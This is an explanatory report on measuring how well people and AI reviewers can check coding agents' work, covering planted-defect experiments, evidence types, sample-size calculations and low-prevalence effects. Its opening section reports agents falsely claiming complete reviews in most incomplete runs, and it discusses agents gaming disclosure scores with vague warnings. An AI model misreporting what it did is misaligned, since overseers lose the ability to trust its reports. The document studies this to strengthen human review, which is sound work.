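Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, obtained such a record by giving agents collections of files to review, such as a code repository or a set of proofs, and asking them to report how they had scoped the review. The agents' logs show which files they opened, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68%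 of 1,140 runs.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. An AI judge sorted the final reports of the incomplete runs into three groups:

| Final report | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the review was incomplete | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Does not mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claims a complete review | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Runs that opened every file missed 32.4% of the defects. The runs that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, so a benchmark that counted only defects found would rank them last. But of the incomplete reviews, only theirs came with a warning to keep looking. An evaluation should score the quality of the review separately from how honestly the report describes its gaps.

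These rates don't apply to ordinary tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. When they required agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, more runs covered every file, but agents still did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

When agents admit a gap, the admission seems reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared final reports with the record of what happened. All nine unsupported reports were claims of completion, and all 21 reports of partial completion or failure were consistent with the record.

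For code changes, the evaluator can list the required parts of the task, find the ones the agent did not finish, and count how many of these the description mentions. A mention should count only if it is specific enough for a reader to find the gap. Otherwise an agent could get full marks by ending every description with a warning that some edge cases may remain. The evaluator can also guard against this by counting false admissions, where the agent reports a gap that does not exist.

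### Evidence that someone else has checked

Agents' claims are often wrong, so a reviewer needs a way to check them. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the same reviewers different kinds of evidence about the same patches. All of the reviewers were AI models, and people might use the evidence quite differently.

The researchers collected 411 traces and labelled each one by running the official tests. They added 101 controlled cases, mostly correct reference patches and patches from which they had deleted one necessary piece. Only 213 of the traces, 154 from GPT-5.4 and 59 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, come from sets that include faulty patches. The other 198 traces contain either a correct patch or no code change, so they can't show whether a reviewer catches faulty code.

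Of the 154 GPT-5.4 traces, 101 were defective, and 76 of those were omissions, like the missing case in the Django patch. A diff shows only what the agent changed, so reviewers have to work out for themselves what is missing. The smallest reviewer model, Llama-3.1 8B, accepted all nine omissions in a trial set when it saw only the diff. The agent's full log, which is testimony, was little better, since Qwen-2.5 32B caught only 17% of omissions with it.

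Structured evidence, which the review system organizes but does not check, made the reviewers more likely to reject both defective and acceptable patches. On the trial set, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects from the diff alone and 91% with structured evidence, but with that evidence it also rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. The unchecked warnings help explain these mistaken rejections. One correct patch came with a warning that it edited test files, and another with a warning that its log contained output resembling a failure. Both warnings were accurate but irrelevant to whether the patches were correct.

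The main comparison used the 122 GPT-5.4 traces outside the trial set. Official test results served as the grounded evidence:

| Reviewer | Structured: catch rate | Structured: over-rejection | Official tests: catch rate | Official tests: over-rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
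| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With structured evidence, four of the six reviewers rejected good patches nearly as often as bad ones, and the other two rejected good patches slightly more often. With test results, five of the six rejected more bad patches and fewer good ones. Larger models were not consistently better.

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the same official tests had supplied the correct answers. A reviewer only had to read whether the tests had passed and repeat the verdict. Guo and colleagues present the scores as an upper bound because no real review system has the hidden tests. Even so, the smallest model sometimes rejected a patch for failing the tests while citing a line showing that they had passed. The researchers therefore recommend that a program act directly on a decisive test result.

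### What happens without the official tests

They also built a version that could run in practice. It works through a patch in stages and stops at the first decision:

1. Reject the output if it contains no code change.
2. Reject it if the patch causes an error that static analysis, which examines code without running it, can detect.
3. Have a model write a test from the issue and the patch, and keep the test only if it fails on the old code for the right reason. Reject the patch if the test still fails on the new code, and accept it if the test passes.
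4. If no usable test exists, ask Llama-3.1 8B, which may answer "uncertain."

On 121 held-out traces from GPT-5.4, this system caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches. On the 59 Gemini traces, it caught 80% of the defects and rejected 67% of the acceptable patches.

The published rates are enough to reconstruct the 121 decisions:

| | Defective patches (89) | Acceptable patches (32) |
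|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 68 | 21 |
| Accepted | 15 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 6 | 7 |

So 15 of the 19 accepted patches (79%) were defective, compared with 74% of all the patches. With so few acceptances, the difference could be due to chance, but the system did not lower the defect rate of accepted patches below what it would have been with no review.

The last stage, where a model judged the patch without a decisive check, produced 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82% were defective. But only 30% of the patches that passed were acceptable, roughly the same share as among all patches that changed any code, so passing was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable. In one case, the generated test covered only one of the behaviors that the official tests checked.

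Judging by surveys, people seem to want grounded evidence too. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61% of practitioners said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools show which claims a person has validated and which the AI merely generated.

An evaluator can score how checkable an explanation is by taking each claim that matters to the decision and recording whether the best evidence for it is testimony, structured or grounded. The score is the share of these claims that have grounded evidence. As in FrontierCode, a test that the agent supplies should count only if it fails on the old code.

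### Whether readable reasoning shows what mattered

Some agents also provide their written reasoning. A reviewer short of time might read it to find the steps the answer depended on and check those first. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text reveals which steps those are.

One study measured a step's importance by its effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The researchers let the model continue 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and began to check. The first check had no effect. The second found a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, although the two steps looked much alike.

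The researchers counted a step as consequential if it changed this chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one small model's solutions to mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps qualified. AI judges that read the text were poor at finding these steps. Models that Du and colleagues trained for the task did much better, but mainly on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked as most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions, but only 8% to 16% were in correct ones. Part of the difference may be that many wrong solutions go wrong at the step that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

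This is evidence against using a model's reasoning to decide where to look, but weaker evidence against reading the reasoning as an argument. A step can be logically necessary and still score zero if the model would have reached the same answer from any point in its reasoning. A reviewer who checks a proof line by line needs each line to follow from the ones before, whether or not it affected what the model wrote. The experiments used small models and AI readers, so they don't show how well people would do.

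### Questions for the reader

An explanation can be true, complete and checkable and still not help the reader. One way to test whether it helps is to have reviewers study a change, with or without its explanation, and then answer questions about it. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Participants read a piece of code and then answer four questions in random order. The code stays visible, so the questions don't test memory. They can't return to earlier questions or use AI tools.

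The type of question used to test a reviewer's understanding matters. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* summarizes an experiment in which 69 people wrote code with and without AI and then answered questions about their own work. Using AI reduced the odds of a correct answer by 42%, but the effect was significant only for open questions, such as why the participant had implemented something in a particular way, and not for questions about where the code did something. The participants had written the code rather than reviewed it, but the result suggests that "Which function sets the shipping fee?" is a poor test of understanding. "What does a customer pay for a €50 order in the phone app, and why?" is better, because the description alone doesn't contain the answer.

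Participants who expect a comprehension test may study the code unusually hard. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) therefore told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, and revealed the questions only later. A reviewer who understands most of a change may answer such questions well and still approve the one line that is wrong, so the experiment should also ask participants whether they would approve the change.

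### The case that explanations help

Reviewers ask for explanations because a diff can't show why the author chose one approach over another, and because an accurate description saves them from working out the purpose of every edit.

Well-organized descriptions are associated with faster reviews, but may not cause them. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions in 33,596 pull requests by five agents. OpenAI Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, and its pull requests had the highest merge rate and the shortest median completion time. That median was 0.02 hours, a little over a minute, which is hardly enough time to read a description and a diff. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the pattern.

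Experimental support is more limited. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites research in which people with little programming experience used plain-language explanations to understand and fix AI-written code. Outside programming, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with an AI's help (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Participants relied on correct AI answers more when they came with an explanation, as a good explanation should ensure.

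### The case that they create unearned trust

The same participants also relied more on *incorrect* answers when those answers came with an explanation. Links to sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, though only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. Kim and colleagues thus found that explanations helped people detect errors mainly when they included something to check or visibly contradicted themselves.

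*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to code review. In it, 86 Python programmers read a function and an assertion (a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result) and decided whether the assertion was right. Half of the assertions were wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. One function returned the elements that two lists have in common, each listed once. The faulty assertion expected duplicates from the first list to remain. Only 10% of participants who saw it noticed the fault, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function.

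Overall, participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. The catch rate was therefore 49% and the over-rejection rate 26%. Such a review would make the odds that an accepted assertion is wrong only about 31% lower.

Kaufman and colleagues also varied the comment that came with each assertion. Participants saw either no comment or one that matched the assertion exactly, demanded too much, left out a condition, or did both. They spent longer on assertions with comments, but even exact comments did not significantly improve their accuracy. Comments that left out a condition reduced the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with exact comments, and participants were more confident with them than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5). An agent that has overlooked a detail will write a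 summary with the same kind of omission.

Two further experiments show that explanations influence people, but they don't show whether explanations make people more accurate. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that comments in AI-generated code affected how much of it programmers adopted, regardless of the programmers' expertise. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that more explanation made software engineers trust an AI reviewer more. Whether that trust was deserved depends on how often the AI was right, which the experiment did not vary.

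### Telling help from unearned trust

To tell whether explanations help reviewers judge outputs or only create trust, an experimenter has to attach the same style of explanation to right and wrong outputs, and compare reviewers who see the explanations with reviewers who don't. Those who see them will accept more of the right outputs and reject more of the wrong ones if the explanations help, but will accept more of both if the explanations only create trust.

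Take two invented styles of description. Reviewers judge 100 changes, of which 80 are acceptable and 20 defective:

| | No explanation | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable changes accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| Defective changes accepted (of 20) | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 81% | 75% |
| Defective share of accepted work | 14.3% | 9.3% | 16.0% |

A study that used only acceptable changes would find the two styles equally good. Total accuracy is also misleading, because style B raises it from 70% to 75% while letting through more defects. Most of the changes are good, so an explanation that makes reviewers more lenient will raise their total accuracy. The difference between the styles appears only in the results for defective changes, so an experiment should report the catch rate and the over-rejection rate separately for each style.

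A study of trust in AI code review proposes a similar design for future work, with three levels of explanation crossed with correct and flawed recommendations. Kaufman and colleagues have already run such an experiment for assertions, and their five comment conditions suggest that an explanation of a faulty output can either hide the fault or describe it accurately. Suppose the request was for free shipping on orders of €50 or more, but the shop's code gives it only above €50. The agent might write "free for orders of €50 or more," which repeats the request and hides the fault. Or it might write "free for orders over €50," which describes the code correctly and lets a careful reader spot the difference from the request. Agents produce both kinds of explanation, so the experiment needs both, written with the same length, layout and confidence.

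The instructions given to reviewers also matter. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* told participants to distrust the AI and rewarded them for doing so, to learn whether they could detect flaws at all. Reviewers at work get no such warning about a particular change. An experiment meant to predict ordinary review should leave the warning out, because an explanation that passes the test with suspicious readers may still fail with busy ones.

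## Planting errors and counting how many human reviewers catch

To find out how many defects reviewers catch, an evaluator has to know where the defects are. The most direct method is to take correct outputs, plant an error in some of them, and see which outputs reviewers reject. The catch rate is the share of altered outputs they reject, and the over-rejection rate is the share of unaltered outputs they reject.

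The procedure has eight steps:

1. Collect real agent outputs that careful checking has shown to be correct.
2. Choose types of error that agents actually make.
3. Plant one error in each of a random selection of the outputs.
4. Leave the rest untouched as controls.
5. Assign outputs to reviewers at random, and don't reveal which contain errors.
6. Give every review the same time limit.
7. Count an error as found only if the reviewer points to it.
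8. Record how confident the reviewer is in each verdict.

### Preparing the outputs

Suppose two agents have correctly written the online shop's free-shipping rule, one in plain steps and the other as a single dense expression. The evaluator changes one comparison in each:

```python
# First agent: correct, then with the planted error
if total >= 50: return 0
if total > 50: return 0

# Second agent: correct, then with the planted error
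return (total < 50) * (5 + 7 * express)
return (total <= 50) * (5 + 7 * express)
```

Both altered versions charge for shipping on an order of exactly €50. If reviewers catch this error more often in the first agent's work, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the reason must be how the agents wrote and presented their code.

Outputs that pass their tests may still contain defects that nobody planted, which inflates the over-rejection rate when reviewers catch them. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers rejected patches labelled as correct 27 times. In 24 of those rejections, the reviewer named a real defect, and in 18 the project's official fix had the same defect. Only one rejection named a nonexistent defect, and the researchers could not verify the other two. Counting all 27 as over-rejections would mostly penalize reviewers for finding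 real defects.

One person's approval is not enough to certify a control either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors re-examine ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that another contractor had rated flawless. When an AI critic had reported a problem and the contractors could read its criticism, they judged that 24% of the answers deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who had no criticism to read rated only 6% of the answers rated flawless that poorly. It is therefore worth having several people and AI reviewers search the outputs for defects beforehand, and checking every rejected control for a real defect afterwards.

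Using only correct outputs also favors tasks that the agent finds easy. The catch rate may be lower on harder work.

Planted errors should resemble the agent's own. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that studies most often report functional and stability bugs (roughly, wrong results and crashes). *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compared more than 500,000 code samples and found more unused constructs, leftover debugging code and high-risk security vulnerabilities in the AI-written code, and more maintainability problems in the human-written code. An error from a catalogue of human mistakes can therefore look out of place in an agent's code, and a reviewer may notice it for that reason alone. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that AI-written code is hard to review because it looks plausible even when it is wrong.

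Some of the planted errors should be omissions, which were the most common fault in the GPT-5.4 patches that Guo and colleagues labelled. An evaluator can plant an omission as Guo and colleagues did, by deleting the code for a required case.

Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. If human reviewers did the same, the experiment could not distinguish a reviewable agent from an unreviewable one. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) is a source of harder examples. It covers 187 bugs that reviewers missed in 173 pull requests, though these date from before coding agents.

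The evaluator can collect real errors instead of inventing them. The wrong assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were nearly all mistakes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made, and each had a correct counterpart for the same function. For code changes, the evaluator can look for a task that the same agent solved in one attempt and failed in another. However, the two attempts will differ in more than the error.

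Each altered output should contain only one error. If it has two, a reviewer may find one, reject the output and never look for the other. Wynter wrote an automatic check for each planted defect before opening the pull request, then confirmed that the check detected the defect in the altered code but not in the original. The evaluator should also rerun the agent's tests, because a failing test would reveal the error immediately. In the shop example, a test with a total of exactly 50 would fail. A log that still shows the original code would also reveal the error.

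The position of an error can affect whether reviewers find it. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 people reviewed a change with two planted defects, and about half found each one. The position of the file affected how often reviewers found one defect but had no significant effect on the other. Most participants did not believe that position had influenced them. When comparing agents, evaluators should keep the file order the same, or randomize it if the order is not part of what the agent delivers.

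An edit made by hand may leave traces, such as slightly different formatting. McAleese and colleagues trained AI classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so the edits probably left no obvious traces. A simpler safeguard is to add a few controls with harmless edits, such as a renamed variable. If reviewers reject these more often than untouched controls, they are probably reacting to the editing.

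### Running the reviews

Reviewers who expect an error in every output will search harder than they would at work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had people complete two rounds of programming tasks with an agent, and showed them their results after the first round. The share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said a failure in the first round had made them suspect "there might be a trap in the questions." Practice may also have helped.

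Evaluators should therefore tell reviewers that some outputs are correct and some may not be, without giving the proportion, and hold back all results until the end. The instructions shouldn't mention the type of error either. Çalikli and Bacchelli tested instructions that name the type of error in an experiment with 150 people, explicitly asking some of them to focus on security.

Experimenters should prepare a correct and an altered version of every output and show each reviewer only one of them, chosen at random. If only some outputs had an altered version, the errors could by chance all fall in the most confusing ones. Reviewers should know that an AI wrote the code, as they would at work, but not which agent it was.

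Labelling code as AI-generated can change how people review it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners four pull requests of about 77 lines each, all written by people. Participants looked at passages labelled as AI-generated up to 60% longer, though they scanned them no more thoroughly. The researchers had injected faults into every file but chose not to score whether anyone found them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 28 developers checked code more and repaired it better when they knew an AI had written it.

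Reviewability depends on the time available, so the catch rate needs a stated time limit. Khojah and colleagues allowed ten minutes per pull request, while the contractors who reviewed short code answers for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes. Reviewers will miss nearly every error if the limit is too short, and may catch nearly every error if it is too long. Researchers can run a pilot to find a limit at which reviewers catch roughly half the errors, which leaves room for differences in both directions. The session also has to be short enough to hold reviewers' attention. In a pilot, Kaufman and Murali found that attention began to fade after ten short items.

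A reviewer who rejects one output in five at random will reject 20% of the defective ones without finding any errors, so reviewers should have to name the faulty line and describe what goes wrong. Someone who doesn't know which agent produced the output then compares the answer with a description of the error written in advance. Evaluators should still record all rejections, because rejecting a defective output keeps it out of the project, whatever the reason. The formula for defects in accepted work therefore uses the share of defective outputs rejected, while the share of planted errors located is a better measure of detection.

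The definition of success can change the result noticeably. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded 71 encounters with a hidden defect. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a test with the wrong result, in 35 encounters (49%). They recognized the defect from that evidence in 30 encounters (42%) and delivered corrected code in 28 (39%), including two where they reached the fix another way.

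Finally, reviewers should rate how sure they are of each verdict. The ratings show whether a team could use its reviewers' doubts to decide which changes need a second look. The evidence so far is discouraging. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to resolve a defect.

### What people caught in experiments

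Dissanayake and colleagues' study is among the closest to a test of how well people check an agent's code. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and the researchers had told them that passing the checks did not guarantee correctness.

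| Task | Hidden defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
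| Merge duplicate tags | Treats differently capitalized tags as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The defect that participants missed most often was a `<=` where the code needed `<`, the same kind of mistake as in the shipping example. Participants who called themselves advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference.

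The tasks were short. Participants were finishing the work themselves instead of accepting or rejecting it, so the study gives something like a catch rate but no over-rejection rate.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), presented at the software engineering conference FSE, reports a larger experiment that tested whether code complexity affects people's decisions. In it, 385 participants reviewed a change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The surrounding code was either simple or complex, a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and the revision was either correct or incorrect. Each participant saw only one combination of complexity and label.

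Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. This is stronger evidence than the associations between size and detection in past pull requests, because the researchers chose how complex the code was. It suggests that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors when agents write needlessly complex code. However, participants judged a single suggested revision, and the results may differ for a whole change written by an agent.

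The AI label had no statistically supported effect. If half the participants saw an incorrect revision, about 96 saw one under each label. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect only a difference in acceptance of about 20 percentage points or more, so the label may still have a smaller effect.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues compared how many inserted bugs human reviewers and AI critics caught. The models they used are now far out of date, but the method is still useful. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code. They caught substantially fewer of the bugs than the AI critics did, even though this selection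 worked against the critics. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

None of these experiments compares how reviewable different agents' work is, and no public benchmark appears to score agents by how many planted errors people catch in their outputs. Wynter's planted defects test whether agents can repair code, and CRBugBench tests AI reviewers on past bugs. In August 2026, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) still listed as future work a benchmark for comparing AI reviewers on defects planted in realistic pull requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists detection of planted defects among the things teams could measure for themselves when they test labels on AI-written code.

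### How many reviewers an experiment needs

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors in one agent's work and 45% in another's. An experiment needs enough judgments to tell this difference from chance. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the true rates are 60% and 45%, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. The number of independent judgments needed for each agent is

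n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, the top of the fraction is (1.384 + 0.587)², or about 3.88, and the bottom is 0.0225, which gives 173 judgments per agent.

That would be enough if 173 people each reviewed one defective output. Usually each person reviews several, and a skilled reviewer will tend to do well on all of them. The sample then has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With six judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5. The experiment needs about 260 judgments per agent, which requires 44 reviewers for each agent and 88 in all.

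The counts in Dissanayake and colleagues' study provide a rough check on the correlation of 0.1. Of the 35 participants with two usable results, six resolved both hidden defects, 16 resolved one and 13 resolved neither. The correlation is about 0.11 after allowing for the higher success rate in the second round. With only 35 people, the true value could be from below zero to about 0.4. If it were 0.4, each agent would need 87 reviewers.

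Only defective outputs count toward these numbers. If half the outputs are controls, each person must review twelve outputs to judge six planted errors. At 20 minutes per review, the 88 reviewers would spend 352 hours. The controls need a large sample too, since distinguishing an over-rejection rate of 10% from one of 20% takes 199 independent judgments per agent.

A study needs fewer reviewers if everyone reviews both agents' work, because differences between people then largely cancel out. If each person judged three planted errors from each agent, 52 reviewers would be enough, assuming the correlation is the same within and between agents.

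The number of different errors matters as well. A standard 95% interval for Dissanayake and colleagues' overall rate of 39%, based on 71 separate results, would be about 28% to 51%. But the study used only six hidden defects, and the rate varied from 8% to 75% between them. Treating those six as a sample of all similar defects widens the interval to about 15% to 64%. Planting more kinds of error would narrow it, but adding reviewers would help little. This problem affects a comparison between agents less if both agents' outputs contain the same errors.

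Most experiments on code review are much smaller than these calculations require. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested whether an automatic review helps people find injected problems, using 29 developers and 72 reviews. An experiment of that size can detect only large differences.

### Estimating the defects nobody planted

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real defects are in a batch of work. For this purpose, called error seeding, the evaluator uses ordinary outputs without first removing the defective ones. Suppose the evaluator plants 20 errors and reviewers find 12 of them. The reviewers also find 9 native defects, which are defects the agent made itself. They caught 12/20, or 60%, of the planted errors. If they caught the same share of native defects, the total number of native defects is

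9 / 0.60 = 15

About six native defects therefore remain undiscovered.

This estimate is rough even if the method's assumption holds. The 95% interval for a catch rate of 12 out of 20 is about 39% to 78%, which puts the number of native defects between 12 and 23. Chance also affects how many native defects the reviewers found, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The method assumes that planted and native defects are equally hard to find. If reviewers actually caught 80% of the native defects, there would be about 11 in total, and if they caught 40%, about 22.

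McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe, and harder for people to catch, than bugs the model had made itself. Using the catch rate on inserted bugs like these to estimate how many bugs the model made would give too high a number. But a person had already caught every natural bug in their comparison, which excludes the hardest ones, so the comparison doesn't show how inserted bugs compare with all the bugs that models make.

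An evaluator can test the assumption that reviewers catch native defects at the same rate as planted ones by having others search independently for native defects, such as specialists with unlimited time. If the specialists find 10 and the original reviewers had caught 6 of those, the native catch rate is 60%, the same as for the planted errors. If the original reviewers had caught only 3, the native catch rate would be about 30% and the estimated total of native defects would rise to 30.

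This test is also imperfect, because ten defects is a very small sample and both searches will tend to find the easy defects. That bias will make the native catch rate look too high and the estimated total too low.

### When defects are rare

Half the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were wrong, and two thirds of the tasks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study began with defective code. As agents improve, reviewers at work will see defects much less often, and research on other tasks suggests that they will miss a larger share of defects when defects are rarer.

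Most of this evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. The results showed signs of publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the published average.

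In code review, such a shift would lower both the catch rate and the over-rejection rate. In this invented example, a reviewer's ability stays the same and only the willingness to reject changes:

| | Half the outputs are defective | One output in ten is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Over-rejection rate | 20% | 9% |
| Ability to tell good from bad (d′) | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the difference between the two rates after converting each to a position on the standard normal curve. For the first column, it is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1.

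A team that used the first column's rates to predict its results when 10% of outputs are defective would expect 5.3% of its accepted work to be defective, but the actual figure would be 6.8%. An experiment with many defective outputs can still compare two agents, but its catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Reporting d′ alongside the two rates helps because d′ should change less with the share of defective outputs.

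Researchers can also show reviewers a correct and a defective solution together and ask which is correct, so that reviewers' willingness to reject work doesn't affect the result. McAleese and colleagues did this using solutions to programming-contest problems, with a 20-minute limit, and people's accuracy fell as the problems got harder. But reviewers at work rarely have a correct version to compare against.

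People may miss rare targets for several reasons. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback showed them how rare targets were.

Using several reviewers does not always help. In the image-labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's answers usually reduced misses, but not in one condition where 10% of images were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. The same arithmetic applies to code review by majority vote. If three reviewers each catch 40% of defects independently, a majority will catch only 35%. Letting any one of them block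 a change would catch 78%, but would also reject more good work.

No published code-review experiment appears to have varied the share of defective changes to test this effect. The nearest evidence is an observational study, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers may have become less careful, or the agents' work may have deserved more approvals, but nobody knows which because nobody knows how many of the changes were defective.

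In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that recent experience affects whether people resolve hidden defects, but the evidence is weak because the second group had only six people.

A direct test could give two groups of reviewers the same planted errors, with half the outputs defective for one group and a tenth for the other. It would take a lot of reviewer time, because each reviewer in the second group would have to read ten outputs for every planted error. Six errors would mean 60 reviews per reviewer, or 20 hours at 20 minutes per review.

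A team could spread out that work by planting errors in its ordinary review queue, as many airports do when they project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. But this may change how people review. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 102 students searched for a rare letter among similar ones. Adding trials that contained the target, with feedback, improved detection of the real targets. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and was largely limited to targets like the planted ones.

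A planted boundary error might make reviewers better at finding boundary errors but not at noticing missing features. The reviewers would also know they are being tested, so the measured catch rate could be too high for a team that isn't. Whoever plants the errors must also record each one and block the change from merging until the error is removed.

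## Using AI reviewers in place of people

The planted-error experiment above needs 88 people and 352 hours of reviewing to compare two agents, and someone would have to repeat it for every new agent. A proxy reviewer, an AI model that judges outputs in place of people, is much cheaper. In CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues paid an average of $2.97 per change for the best AI reviewer, which took about ten minutes on each change. At that price, the experiment's 1,056 reviews would cost about $3,100, and they could all run at once. The evaluator could repeat them with the same model and instructions, and the proxy wouldn't get tired or start to expect errors.

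Even if the proxy catches as many errors as people do, these savings are worthwhile only if the same outputs are hard for both to judge.

### Equal catch rates, different misses

Suppose two agents solve the same 20 tasks correctly, agent A in plain steps and agent B in dense expressions. An evaluator plants the same error in both versions of each task, which gives 40 defective outputs. Each one goes to the proxy and to a different person. These are invented results:

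| | Agent A | Agent B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both catch the error | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Only the person catches it | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Only the proxy catches it | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Neither catches it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| People's catch rate | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Proxy's catch rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Human reviewers and the AI proxy both catch 24 of the 40 errors in agent A's work. People catch far fewer in agent B's denser code, but the proxy reads dense code as easily as plain code. An evaluator who used only the proxy would report that the two agents are equally reviewable.

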